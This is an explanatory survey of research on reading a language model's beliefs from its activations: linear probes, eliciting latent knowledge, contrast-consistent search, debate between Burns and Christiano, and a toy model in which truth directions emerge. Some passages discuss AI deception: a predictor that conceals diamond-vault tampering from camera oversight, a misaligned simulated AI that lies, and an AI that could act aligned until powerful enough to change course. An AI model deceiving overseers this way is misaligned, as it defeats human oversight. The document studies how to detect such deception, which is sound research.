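# Regularities in neural network representations and their use in identifying a model's beliefs without labels

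## Activations, probes and the problem of reading a model's beliefs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers that encode the text so far, which researchers can record and study. Some researchers ask whether these numbers contain something like the model's own view of what is true, and whether anyone could find that view without using questions whose answers are already known. They hope to do so by using regularities, meaning differences between the numbers for true and false statements that hold across many statements. A working method would be most useful where people cannot check a model's answers themselves.

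### From a statement to a direction

A language model first splits a statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction, drawing on the other tokens in the text, and adds it to the vectors it received. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this step as x ↦ x + r(x) for a family of image-recognition networks, and the transformers in today's language models have the same additive form. The vectors a network computes at each layer are its activations. To get one vector for a whole statement, researchers often take the activation at the last token, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

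Passing an input through more layers adds no information about that input, but it changes how easily a simple rule can extract the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw computer code of the same picture. The code holds at least as much information, but a person on the savannah could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Similarly, a simple rule can't easily tell from the letters of "Madrid is in Peru" that the sentence is false. If a simple rule can tell this from a middle layer, the network's computation has probably made the fact easier to read.

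A small invented example shows what such a rule looks like. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that a model produced these for four statements:

| Statement | Activation | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Madrid is in Peru | (1, 3) | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven is odd | (5, 4) | 1.6 | 6.2 |
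| Seven is even | (3, 5) | −0.6 | 5.8 |

Neither number in the activation separates true from false by itself. The first, for example, is 2 and 5 for the true statements and 1 and 3 for the false ones. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, such as (0.8, −0.6). Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, so "Madrid is in Spain" gives 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Both true statements give positive values and both false ones give negative values, so this is a truth direction for these four statements. The perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8) separates the statements by subject, with geography at 3.0 or below and arithmetic at 5.8 or above. The points are more spread out along this direction, so a method that selects only for the largest differences would find subject before truth.

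A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a direction from examples. It computes p = σ(θ·h + b), where h is the activation, θ the direction, b a constant that sets the threshold, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With θ = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 0, the probe gives "Madrid is in Spain" a probability of 0.73 and "Seven is even" 0.35. Training the probe adjusts θ and b until p is high for the examples labelled true and low for those labelled false. It doesn't change the model, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured, with almost no increases between layers, although only the final layer is trained directly to separate the classes.

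### Scoring a probe

The simplest measure of a probe is accuracy, the share of correct classifications on examples it did not see in training, but accuracy means little without a comparison. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, whose weights were still random, and its layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A good score can therefore partly reflect the inputs and the probe rather than anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtracting that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this check. The difference tends to be large for linear probes but often shrinks for more flexible ones, which is a major reason to keep probes linear. The check suits properties of single words, but Belinkov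 finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

Many studies report AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses AUROC for probes that predict, from activations partway through a model's written reasoning, whether the final answer will be right. The probes score well above chance early in the reasoning, and their scores generally rise as it proceeds.

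A probe's accuracy can fall on new material while its AUROC stays at 1. Suppose a probe trained on only the two Madrid statements learns the rule "true if the second number is below 2", which classifies both correctly. The statements about seven have second numbers of 4 and 5, so the rule classifies both as false, and accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC is still 1 because the true statement has the lower second number and so ranks ahead of the false one. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a misplaced threshold from a direction that puts the statements in the wrong order, while AUROC depends only on the order.

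Transfer is a probe's performance on data unlike its training data. It tests a truth probe better than performance on similar data does, because in any one collection of statements, truth may coincide with something else, such as how common a phrase is. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) argue more generally in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a successful probe shows the activations encode some property correlated with the one of interest, but not which property it is or how many such properties exist.

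### Information that is present but not used

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present. In one typical network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the team inserted an irrelevant letter, c, into half the strings at random, and probes could still detect it well above chance. These networks were far smaller than current language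 models and of an older design. But in the artificial task, smaller representations encoded less irrelevant information, so the results give no reason to think that large models are free of the problem.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, holds that a successful probe shows only that the activations carry correlational information about a property, and that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is missing.

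To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of a direction tied to the language in which a model writes, sets out the two standard interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along d:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the average activation and d has length 1. In the example above, ablating the truth direction leaves all four statements with the same projection, 0.25, so that no threshold along it can separate them, while their positions along the subject direction do not move. If the model's answers stay as they were after ablation, it was not relying on that direction. The study repeats the intervention with random directions of the same size, since any large enough push may disturb a model.

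Results of such tests vary. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a correctness direction from 200 questions and steered a model along it on 617 others. Moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction had an effect of −0.8, indistinguishable from zero. Some readable directions therefore affect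 behaviour, but each has to be tested separately.

There is also a mathematical reason why the best direction for reading need not be the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the difference between the average activations of two classes, Δμ, with the direction that a standard linear classifier uses, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Correcting by Σ improves reading by tilting the probe away from noisy directions, but the probe then no longer points from one class to the other. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to parts of the activation space where interventions have a strong effect. Steering improved substantially, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, which suggests that ordinary probes rely partly on directions that have little effect on the model.

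### What "belief" means for a language model

In this research, a model can be said to believe a statement if its activations carry the information that the statement is true and the model uses that information to produce its outputs. This definition does not imply awareness or conviction, and philosophers require more before they call something a belief. It is close to the account of knowledge in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives no formal definition, but one of its informal signs of knowledge is a feature of the computation that robustly tracks a fact in the world and helps the model do its task because it tracks that fact. "Latent knowledge" is information of this kind, whether or not the model states it.

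Reading a model's beliefs requires distinguishing what is true, what the model believes, and what it outputs. For example, people often write that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, which is a misconception. One model may repeat the claim because it is common in text, even though the model's activations represent it as false. Another may believe it, in which case its belief and output agree but are both wrong.

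Burns and colleagues tried to make models' outputs differ from their beliefs by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models they tested stayed about as accurate, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Its weights had not changed, which suggests that it kept its knowledge and merely imitated the errors in the prompt, though the answers alone cannot prove this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* instead trained models to make errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Even then, linear probes could usually recover what the model knew, especially in the middle layers.

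A probe's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the truth, rather than how often it agrees with the model's beliefs. If a model is mistaken about one statement in ten, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will score 90%, and a probe that scores 95% on the same statements is detecting something other than those beliefs.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People watching the video would see a safe diamond, but the predictor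 must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People label the cases they understand, in the hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they don't. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two different reporters fit such labels. The direct translator converts the results of the predictor's computation into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers where people judge correctly, so the training data give no basis for selecting the translator, and the simulator fits better where the labels contain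 human mistakes. After undetectable tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

More labels of the same sort do not help, because people cannot label the cases on which the reporters would differ. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways round this. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results with inside knowledge. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates an onlooker who thinks of every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could improve people's understanding and so let them label more cases, but the predictor may still have learned something about the world that even assisted people would miss with a reasonable amount of computation. Each improvement lets people judge more cases, but a reporter that simulates the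 better-informed judge fits the new labels too.

The argument does not show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter would result. They look for any case in which a training method could fail, and they assume for simplicity that both the predictor and people reason with Bayesian networks. They also consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as where the diamond is.

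A linear probe for truth is a very small reporter, so it has the same problem. It is trained on human labels to separate statements that people call true from statements that people call false. If a model represents both its own conclusion and what a person would say, and the two agree on every labelled example, the probe's accuracy on those examples cannot show which of them it has found. Christiano and colleagues raise the same worry about reading a belief from a single neuron, since a neuron that seems to represent the presence of a diamond might instead represent that a human thinks there is one.

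## The argument that structure can stand in for labels

Human labels may fit a model's belief and a person's opinion equally well, so telling the two apart requires another source of information. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, proposed using the structure of truth in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (December 2022). The essay accompanied the paper in which he and his colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks, without labels, for a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. The essay explains why such a search might find a model's beliefs, even if the model knows more than any person.

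He avoided labels because he expected later models to know things that people can't check. A method without labels works the same way on those models as on current ones, so its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. For the same reason, he did not use the model's written answers. A model trained on human text mostly predicts what people would write.

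Burns also noticed a weakness in this reasoning. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", while later models might also represent their own view. If he was right, the earlier models had only the first of these, so the method's success on them does not show which one it would select in a model that has both.

### Three premises about truth

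The argument that an unlabelled search could work at all has three premises:

1. Networks learn features that help them predict. Accurate text tends to continue accurately, so a model can predict better if it represents whether the text so far is true.
2. Such features often have a simple form, perhaps a single direction in the activations.
3. Truth obeys logical constraints that few other features obey. If a statement is true, its negation is false.

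The premise about prediction has a parallel in sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. A review that opens with complaints will probably contain more of them, so representing the sentiment of the opening helps a model predict the rest. But training a model to predict text favors representing whatever helps predict the next words, which need not be truth. One commenter on the essay asked whether a model would predict text any better by representing truth rather than the worldview of the most reliable authors. Where these authors are wrong, their readers and imitators usually repeat the error, so expecting the error improves the model's predictions. Burns agreed that this was probably right by default in many settings, though he thought that representing truth itself would improve prediction in some.

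The evidence he cited for simple form was already old in 2022. The most famous example comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is therefore represented by about the same direction as the difference between "king" and "queen". Researchers had also found evidence of linear representations of sentiment. In computer vision, linear probes could separate the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with remarkably high accuracy, even in some networks that had learned from images without category labels.

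These results make a truth direction plausible, but they concern properties that are easier to detect than truth. Words such as "delightful" indicate the sentiment of a review, whereas nothing in the wording of "Madrid is in Peru" marks it as false. The image categories are a closer comparison, because no single pixel reveals them, but researchers still used labels to fit those probes. A labelled probe can easily find a feature that has a simple form, but simplicity alone doesn't determine which of many simple features an unlabelled method should choose.

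That choice has to rest on the logical constraint. The constraint excludes many features, such as a sentence's subject, length and style, which hardly change when someone negates the sentence. But falsehood also takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, so the constraint alone does not determine which end of a direction means "true". The opinions of any reasonably coherent person satisfy the constraint too, as does a feature that only records whether an answer ends in "Yes" or "No".

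It is also unclear how much the constraint contributed to the published results. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Emmons reports that two standard methods reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy when applied to the differences between the same paired answers. Subtracting one answer's activation from the other's cancels most of what the two share, such as the subject of the question. The pairing may therefore account for most of CCS's accuracy, and the explicit requirement that the probabilities add up to one may contribute little.

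### From current models to superhuman ones

Burns was mainly interested in GPT-n, his name for a hypothetical successor to the models of his time. One of his examples is a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good enough to predict articles about events that have not happened yet. Such a model would contain information that nobody could label as true or false.

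Burns had three worries about applying CCS to GPT-n. First, the method was not yet reliable, though he expected further engineering to fix this. Second, GPT-n might have superhuman knowledge without working out whether an English sentence is true. He compared this with MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. Third, a model that predicts human text would presumably still represent what a human would say, so the search might find that feature instead of the model's belief.

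Burns answered the worry about language with a thought experiment. Suppose a text lists questions too hard for any person, each with its correct answer, and then poses a new question of the same kind. A good predictor that knew the new answer should give it, because every earlier answer was correct. Burns argued that to do this, the model would have to infer that the writer is right about such matters, so representing whether the text is true would again be useful.

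Nobody can write this prompt, since nobody has the answers. He suggested that a different prompt could have a similar effect if it contained some evidence that the writer was truthful and superhuman, or that developers could adjust the training. The argument still has a gap, because a model can complete a list of correct answers by working out the next one, without also computing whether each statement it reads is true. The thought experiment makes it likely that the knowledge affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that a simple probe could read that knowledge as "true" or "false".

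For the worry about rival features, the essay offers four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. It may help to represent whether a statement is true and whether people think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so, unless the prompt mentions him.
2. Researchers can enumerate these features with something like CCS.
3. One of them is the model's own belief.
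4. The choice among them takes only a few bits of information, and unlabelled properties can supply these.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At best it halves the number of candidates, so k bits can pick out one candidate from 2^k. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining, which means 2 to 8 candidates. He thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. Training a probe from scratch means setting thousands of numbers, so using the answers to three well-chosen questions to pick from eight finished probes looks like a small task by comparison.

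A question supplies a full bit only if it splits the candidates evenly, and it supplies no information if they all give the same answer. So although it takes only one bit to separate the model's belief from the human opinion, that bit is hard to get from labels.

Listing the candidates is also difficult. Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then searching for another that is also consistent but decorrelated from the first. Suppose that half the statements are true according to the model's belief, half are true according to human opinion, and the two agree on 90% of the statements. If true is scored as 1 and false as −1, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A search that had already found the human opinion would therefore reject the model's belief if it required the second feature to be uncorrelated with the first. Finding the belief would require either allowing some correlation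 or using questions on which the two often disagree, and choosing such questions takes some prior idea of what the model believes.

### Two ways to settle the remaining choice

Burns gave rough sketches of two tie-breakers. The first, which he credits to Beth Barnes, uses questions that no human can answer but that the model may be able to. Researchers find two truth-like features on ordinary questions, then read both features on the unanswerable ones. A feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50%, because people don't know the answers, while a feature for the model's belief should often give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Researchers would therefore take the feature whose probabilities are further from 50% as the model's belief.

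The following invented example adds a third candidate, the opinion of a crank who has a firm view on everything:

| Statement | What a human would say | The model's belief | What the crank would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven is odd | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Unsolved conjecture A is true | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Unsolved conjecture B is true | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

On the conjectures, ordinary human opinion stays within 0.03 of 0.5, so the rule correctly excludes it. But the crank's opinion is on average as far from 0.5 as the model's, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

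The tie-breaker also assumes that people recognise their own ignorance. One commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, for example when they believe they have all the relevant facts but someone has deceived them, as in the SmartVault after undetectable tampering. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. That answers the objection if both features keep the meaning they had on ordinary questions when applied to these much harder ones. If a direction tracks human opinion only on familiar questions, its value on an unsolved conjecture might be far from 0.5 for some unrelated reason.

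The second tie-breaker is for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system has aims its developers did not intend and might lie to people. Suppose researchers have found this feature and the model's belief, but do not know which is which. Call them A and B, and suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 statements. Those 100 statements are the misaligned system's lies, whichever feature belongs to it. Burns reasoned that the system has to lie deliberately, so its representations should carry information about when it is lying. Researchers would train one probe to predict which statements A and B disagree on from the representations behind A, and another from those behind B. The feature with the more successful probe belongs to the misaligned system. This method needs no human labels because comparing A with B identifies the disagreements.

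This plan requires separate representations for the two. If A and B are two directions in the same activation, that activation contains both values, and a small probe could detect when they disagree, whichever is the lie. Researchers would have to make the model simulate each speaker in turn and compare the activations from the two runs. The plan also requires that the liar not try to hide. Burns expected that it wouldn't, because the model would be using this feature for its own predictions, independently of the proposal, and the simulated liar would not know about the test.

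Another commenter questioned whether a liar has to represent its lies. People often deceive others by deceiving themselves first, and a sufficiently capable AI system might sincerely pursue its operators' goals until it was powerful enough to change course. The commenter granted that the system would have to modify itself precisely, which near-future systems might be unable to do.

Both tie-breakers miss a simulated speaker who is confident, sincere and wrong. The questions that nobody can answer detect a speaker who is unsure, and the test for deliberate lies detects one who knows that what it says is false.

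A third test, proposed in the comments, might rule out some of these speakers. If a feature marks both "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. The commenter expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to pass this test more consistently than its representation of someone else's, because keeping a simulated view free of contradictions takes computation that rarely improves prediction. This depends on how carefully the model simulates other people. Its simulation of a careful but mistaken thinker could be nearly as consistent as its own beliefs.

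### How many truth-like features there might be

The blogger Robert Huben doubted that there would be as few as three features, one each for the beliefs of an ordinary person, an honest superhuman system and a misaligned one. Language models are good at role-play and can imitate a large share of human viewpoints, so he thought there might be hundreds, such as one for a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and another for a superhuman liberal. These would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later raised a similar objection about the many believers a model can simulate.

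Hundreds of candidates would still fall within the 10 bits that Burns was willing to accept, since 9 bits are enough to pick out one of 512. Their number matters less than their kind, because most of Huben's characters are confident and sincere, so the two tie-breakers cannot remove them. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but he wanted an experiment to confirm it.

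A commenter on the essay gave a mathematical reason to expect far more. Suppose that a network stores each fact in its own entry of the activation, with 1 for a statement, −1 for its negation and 0 everywhere else. With three facts, the statements have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction (1, 1, 1) gives all three statements the value 1 and their negations −1. The direction (1, −1, 1) gives the statements 1, −1 and 1, and their negations −1, 1 and −1. It is just as consistent but represents a different opinion about the second fact. There are 2^3 = 8 such directions, one for every possible set of opinions, and for d facts there are 2^d. Picking one takes d bits, as much information as a label for every fact, so in this case negation consistency does not reduce the information needed.

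The commenter did not think that real networks use such a tidy arrangement, but thought they might store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Any combination of groups would then give a consistent direction, so the commenter estimated the number of truth-like features as 2 raised to a power in the hundreds. Another commenter objected that a network cannot contain exponentially many features, because it has a limited number of parameters to compute them. The first replied that the estimate counts every direction that passes the consistency test, whether or not the network uses it.

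Both counts can be right because they count different things. Burns's first hypothesis concerns features that the model consistently represents because they are useful to it, and there may well be few of those. A search such as CCS returns any direction that passes its test, and many more directions can do so. To pick out the useful features among them, researchers would need a further condition, for example that changing the activation along the direction also changes the model's answers.

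### Whether structure or simplicity does the work

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied in the comments under the essay. He agreed with much of it but thought Burns had misplaced the emphasis. In his view, unlabelled methods mostly work when truth has a sufficiently simple representation, and in that case regularised labelled methods should work too. Regularisation means penalising complicated rules during training, so that a simple rule is favoured when several fit the labels.

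In the SmartVault example, the human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude. If the predictor represents the presence of the diamond along a single direction, the direct translator needs only one projection. The translator is then much simpler, so the penalty selects it even though both reporters fit the labels. For Christiano, the core question was therefore whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use your knowledge to give the answer that scores best in training". He was not convinced that Burns's thought experiment about hard questions settled this, because he saw no clear reason why a model that understands things people don't should represent English claims about them in a very simple way.

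His comparison assumes that the simulator must be built from scratch. But a model that predicts human text may already have computed what a person would say. A single projection could read this off too, so the penalty would be the same for both reporters. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 did have such a feature in roughly linear form. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out rivals that a preference for simplicity did not. If so, structure would still help to pick out the right reporter.

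Burns conceded that many unlabelled methods, such as clustering, need truth to have a simple representation. His broader aim was to combine enough properties that only truth would have all of them. Examples include taking opposite values on a statement and its negation, and being confident on questions that people can't answer. None of these properties strictly requires a linear representation, and in preliminary experiments small nonlinear probes had performed about as well as linear ones, though less reliably. He was optimistic that researchers could specify enough properties, and did not expect human oversight to help them much in doing so.

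Christiano and Burns also disagreed about how to use the labels that people do have. Christiano thought that adding labels could only make a method more likely to work, but that a method that needed them to perform well was probably overfitting, which means fitting its training examples in a way that will not carry over to new ones. He thought that working without labels was mainly useful for validation, and was unsure whether to train on consistency and check against labels, or to train on labels and check for consistency. Burns agreed about validation but saw little use in the second approach, because he thought that finding a label-trained probe to be consistent in ways people can check would add little information.

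Burns put about 75% to 80% on his hypothesis that GPT-n would represent the truth of superhuman claims in much the way that current models represent truth-like features, or that developers could easily modify it to do so. Most of this probability came from the possibility of modifying the model. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than minimising the training loss, at least for some time past human level. Burns wondered whether Christiano's figure might be around 60%. The two estimates are for different claims, since a model could represent truth after some modification, as Burns expected, and still not represent it simply enough for Christiano's purposes.

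### What the experiments of 2022 left open

Christiano and Burns also interpreted the results of CCS differently. Burns was surprised that unlabelled activations were enough to compete with the model's own answers at all. Christiano found it unsurprising that CCS could match those answers, since a model should have clean internal features that resemble what it is about to output. He put more weight on how much more accurate CCS was than the answers, and estimated that it covered about half of the accuracy gap between them and a labelled probe. The averages that Burns and colleagues report suggest somewhat less. The model's answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% after a correction for its bias towards particular answers, while CCS reached 71.2% and the labelled probe 83.7%. CCS therefore covered 40% of the gap from the uncorrected answers and 24% from the corrected ones. Christiano added that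 the gap is hard to interpret, because labels probably also teach a probe what the task is.

Huben also considered an accuracy of 71% far too low for questions about whether an AI system is dangerous. He thought the baseline might be too weak, since telling the model to answer as a highly accurate AI system could improve its written answers and reduce the lead of CCS. The misleading prompts had seriously harmed only UnifiedQA's answers, so they were a weak test of whether CCS resists such prompts. He also pointed out that the team had measured agreement with the correct answers, not with what the models believed. A method could do well on factual questions and still fail on questions about what a model intends to do.

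Huben's most technical reservation is that CCS may not fully remove the feature that records whether an answer ends in "Yes" or "No". CCS subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" answers from each of them, and does the same for "No" answers. Suppose the feature is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", but has the wrong sign 10% of the time. The two averages are then 0.8 and −0.8. After the subtraction, a typical "Yes" answer has the value 0.2 and a typical "No" answer −0.2, so the sign still reveals the ending in 90% of cases. Without errors, the subtraction would leave 0 everywhere and remove the feature completely. Burns told Huben by email that, in practice, the method seemed to work rather than find odd features of this kind. Huben accepted the answer, though it rests on the team's experience rather than on anything in the method that excludes such features.

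Burns himself said that the paper gives no evidence that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer, or that the models of 2022 had beliefs in a very meaningful sense. It also does not show that researchers can distinguish what a current or future model believes from what a human would say. The experiments did not recover any superhuman knowledge or test models that actively deceive people, such as a system playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and he thought progress on both depended on better ways to evaluate a method. He also thought CCS was not ready for use. Its accuracy was sometimes no better than chance, and it seemed less consistent on models that generate text one token at a time, for reasons he and his colleagues did not understand well.

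## How a truth direction can form in a small model trained from scratch

Burns's premise is that representing truth helps a network predict text. This is hard to test on real text because true and false statements also differ in style, subject and frequency. For *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial documents without these differences. A truth direction still formed, and the simplest network is small enough to analyze by hand.

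A model's architecture alone does not produce a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on the twelfth layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using held-out statements about animals. The probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights.

### Why the first statement helps to predict the second

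Each artificial document consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A share ρ of the documents are reliable, meaning that both attributes are correct. In the rest, both attributes are random draws from the full list, so an unreliable document can still be correct by chance. The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

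The design builds in what Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones. Their evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% had not happened. In 0.09% of pairs from the same article, neither event had happened, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is modest support, because an accurate article can also mention events that did not happen, as in "the minister did not resign", so the clustering of such mentions does not show that writers' errors cluster too.

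To see what a network gains, suppose that three in four documents are reliable and that the only attributes are Paris, Tokyo, Rome and Madrid. The network has memorised that Paris goes with France and Tokyo with Japan. Given a statement about France followed by "Japan", it must predict the next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

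| What the network uses | Best probability for "Tokyo" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share of reliable documents | 0.81 | 0.99 bits |
| Whether the first statement was correct | 0.94 if correct, 0.25 if not | 0.71 bits |
| Which kind of document it is | 1 if reliable, 0.25 if not | 0.50 bits |

Knowing the kind of document would save about half a bit. The network cannot observe this directly, but checking the first statement already saves more than half of that amount. It doesn't save all of it because a random attribute is correct one time in four. With a longer list of attributes, lucky guesses become rare, and the first statement reveals the kind of document almost perfectly. The saving then approaches

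H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when half the documents are reliable and 0.81 bits at three in four. In most of their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used ρ = 0.99, where it is only 0.08 bits.

### How the network separates true from false

The simplest network has one layer, with a single attention head that gives equal weight to every token so far. Each token z has its own entry in the activation, e(z), and each possible next token has an output entry, u(z), which holds the network's vote for that token. There is also an entry p for the position in the document. Leaving out some terms that are the same in every document, the activation at the second subject is

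v = e(x′) + p + ⅓ W[e(x) + e(y) + e(x′)]

where W is a matrix of weights, the only part of this network that training changes. The network then normalises v, which means dividing it by its own length, and converts the votes into probabilities.

After training on 20 subjects, W had roughly this form, with all four coefficients positive:

W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

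A subject therefore adds a vote for its correct attribute and subtracts its own entry. An attribute does the reverse: it adds the entry of the subject it belongs to, g⁻¹(y), and subtracts a vote for itself. If the coefficients are all 1, the contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel exactly. Those of "France" and "Rome" leave four entries behind, for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, which make the activation longer. When the next subject is Japan, the numbers are as follows:

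| | After "France, Paris" | After "France, Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of v | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Position entry after normalisation | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Vote for Tokyo after normalisation | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Vote for Paris after normalisation | 0 | 0.24 |

Before normalisation, the position entry is 1 after both true and false statements. Dividing by the length makes it larger after a true statement than after a false one, so a probe that reads only this entry can separate the two with a threshold of 0.75. In general, the squared length is greater after a false statement by (2/9)(α₁α₂ + β₁β₂), which is always positive here.

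The same difference improves the prediction. Tokyo has the only positive vote after the true statement but ties with Paris after the false one, so the network gives Tokyo a lower probability in the false case. The loss is then lower than if the network gave a high probability to an answer that is usually wrong, although the ideal prediction would give all attributes equal probability.

Normalisation is essential to this mechanism. Before normalisation, v is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear probe gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so it cannot score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

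Normalisation also helps explain why the cancelling terms form. Training can raise the normalised vote for the correct attribute by increasing that vote or by shrinking the rest of the activation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a version without position entries, three large training steps are enough to produce the cancelling terms. The first step links each subject to its attribute, and the second makes subjects subtract their own entries. The third trains the network to predict the second attribute, which makes the first attribute cancel what the first subject left behind.

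False documents contribute almost nothing to these steps, and the structure forms even when every document is reliable. In this network, the truth direction is a by-product of removing clutter from true documents and doesn't depend on any benefit from detecting false ones. That benefit matters once the network can also learn where to attend. When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention and used only reliable documents, the network learned to ignore the first statement, and no truth direction formed.

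### Memorising first, separating later

In the main experiments, the team trained every part of the network on documents drawn from 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with activations of 256 numbers each. Within 1,000 batches of 128 documents, the network predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of reliable documents. It was almost as confident of that attribute in unreliable documents, where this prediction was usually wrong.

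A linear probe began to separate true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident after a false first statement. In this setting, the network has to memorise the correct attributes first, because it can't recognise a random attribute without knowing the correct one. The long delay is also consistent with the small incentive, since only about 10,000 of the roughly one million documents the network had read by then were unreliable. The delay grew as ρ rose, but a truth direction still formed at ρ = 0.999.

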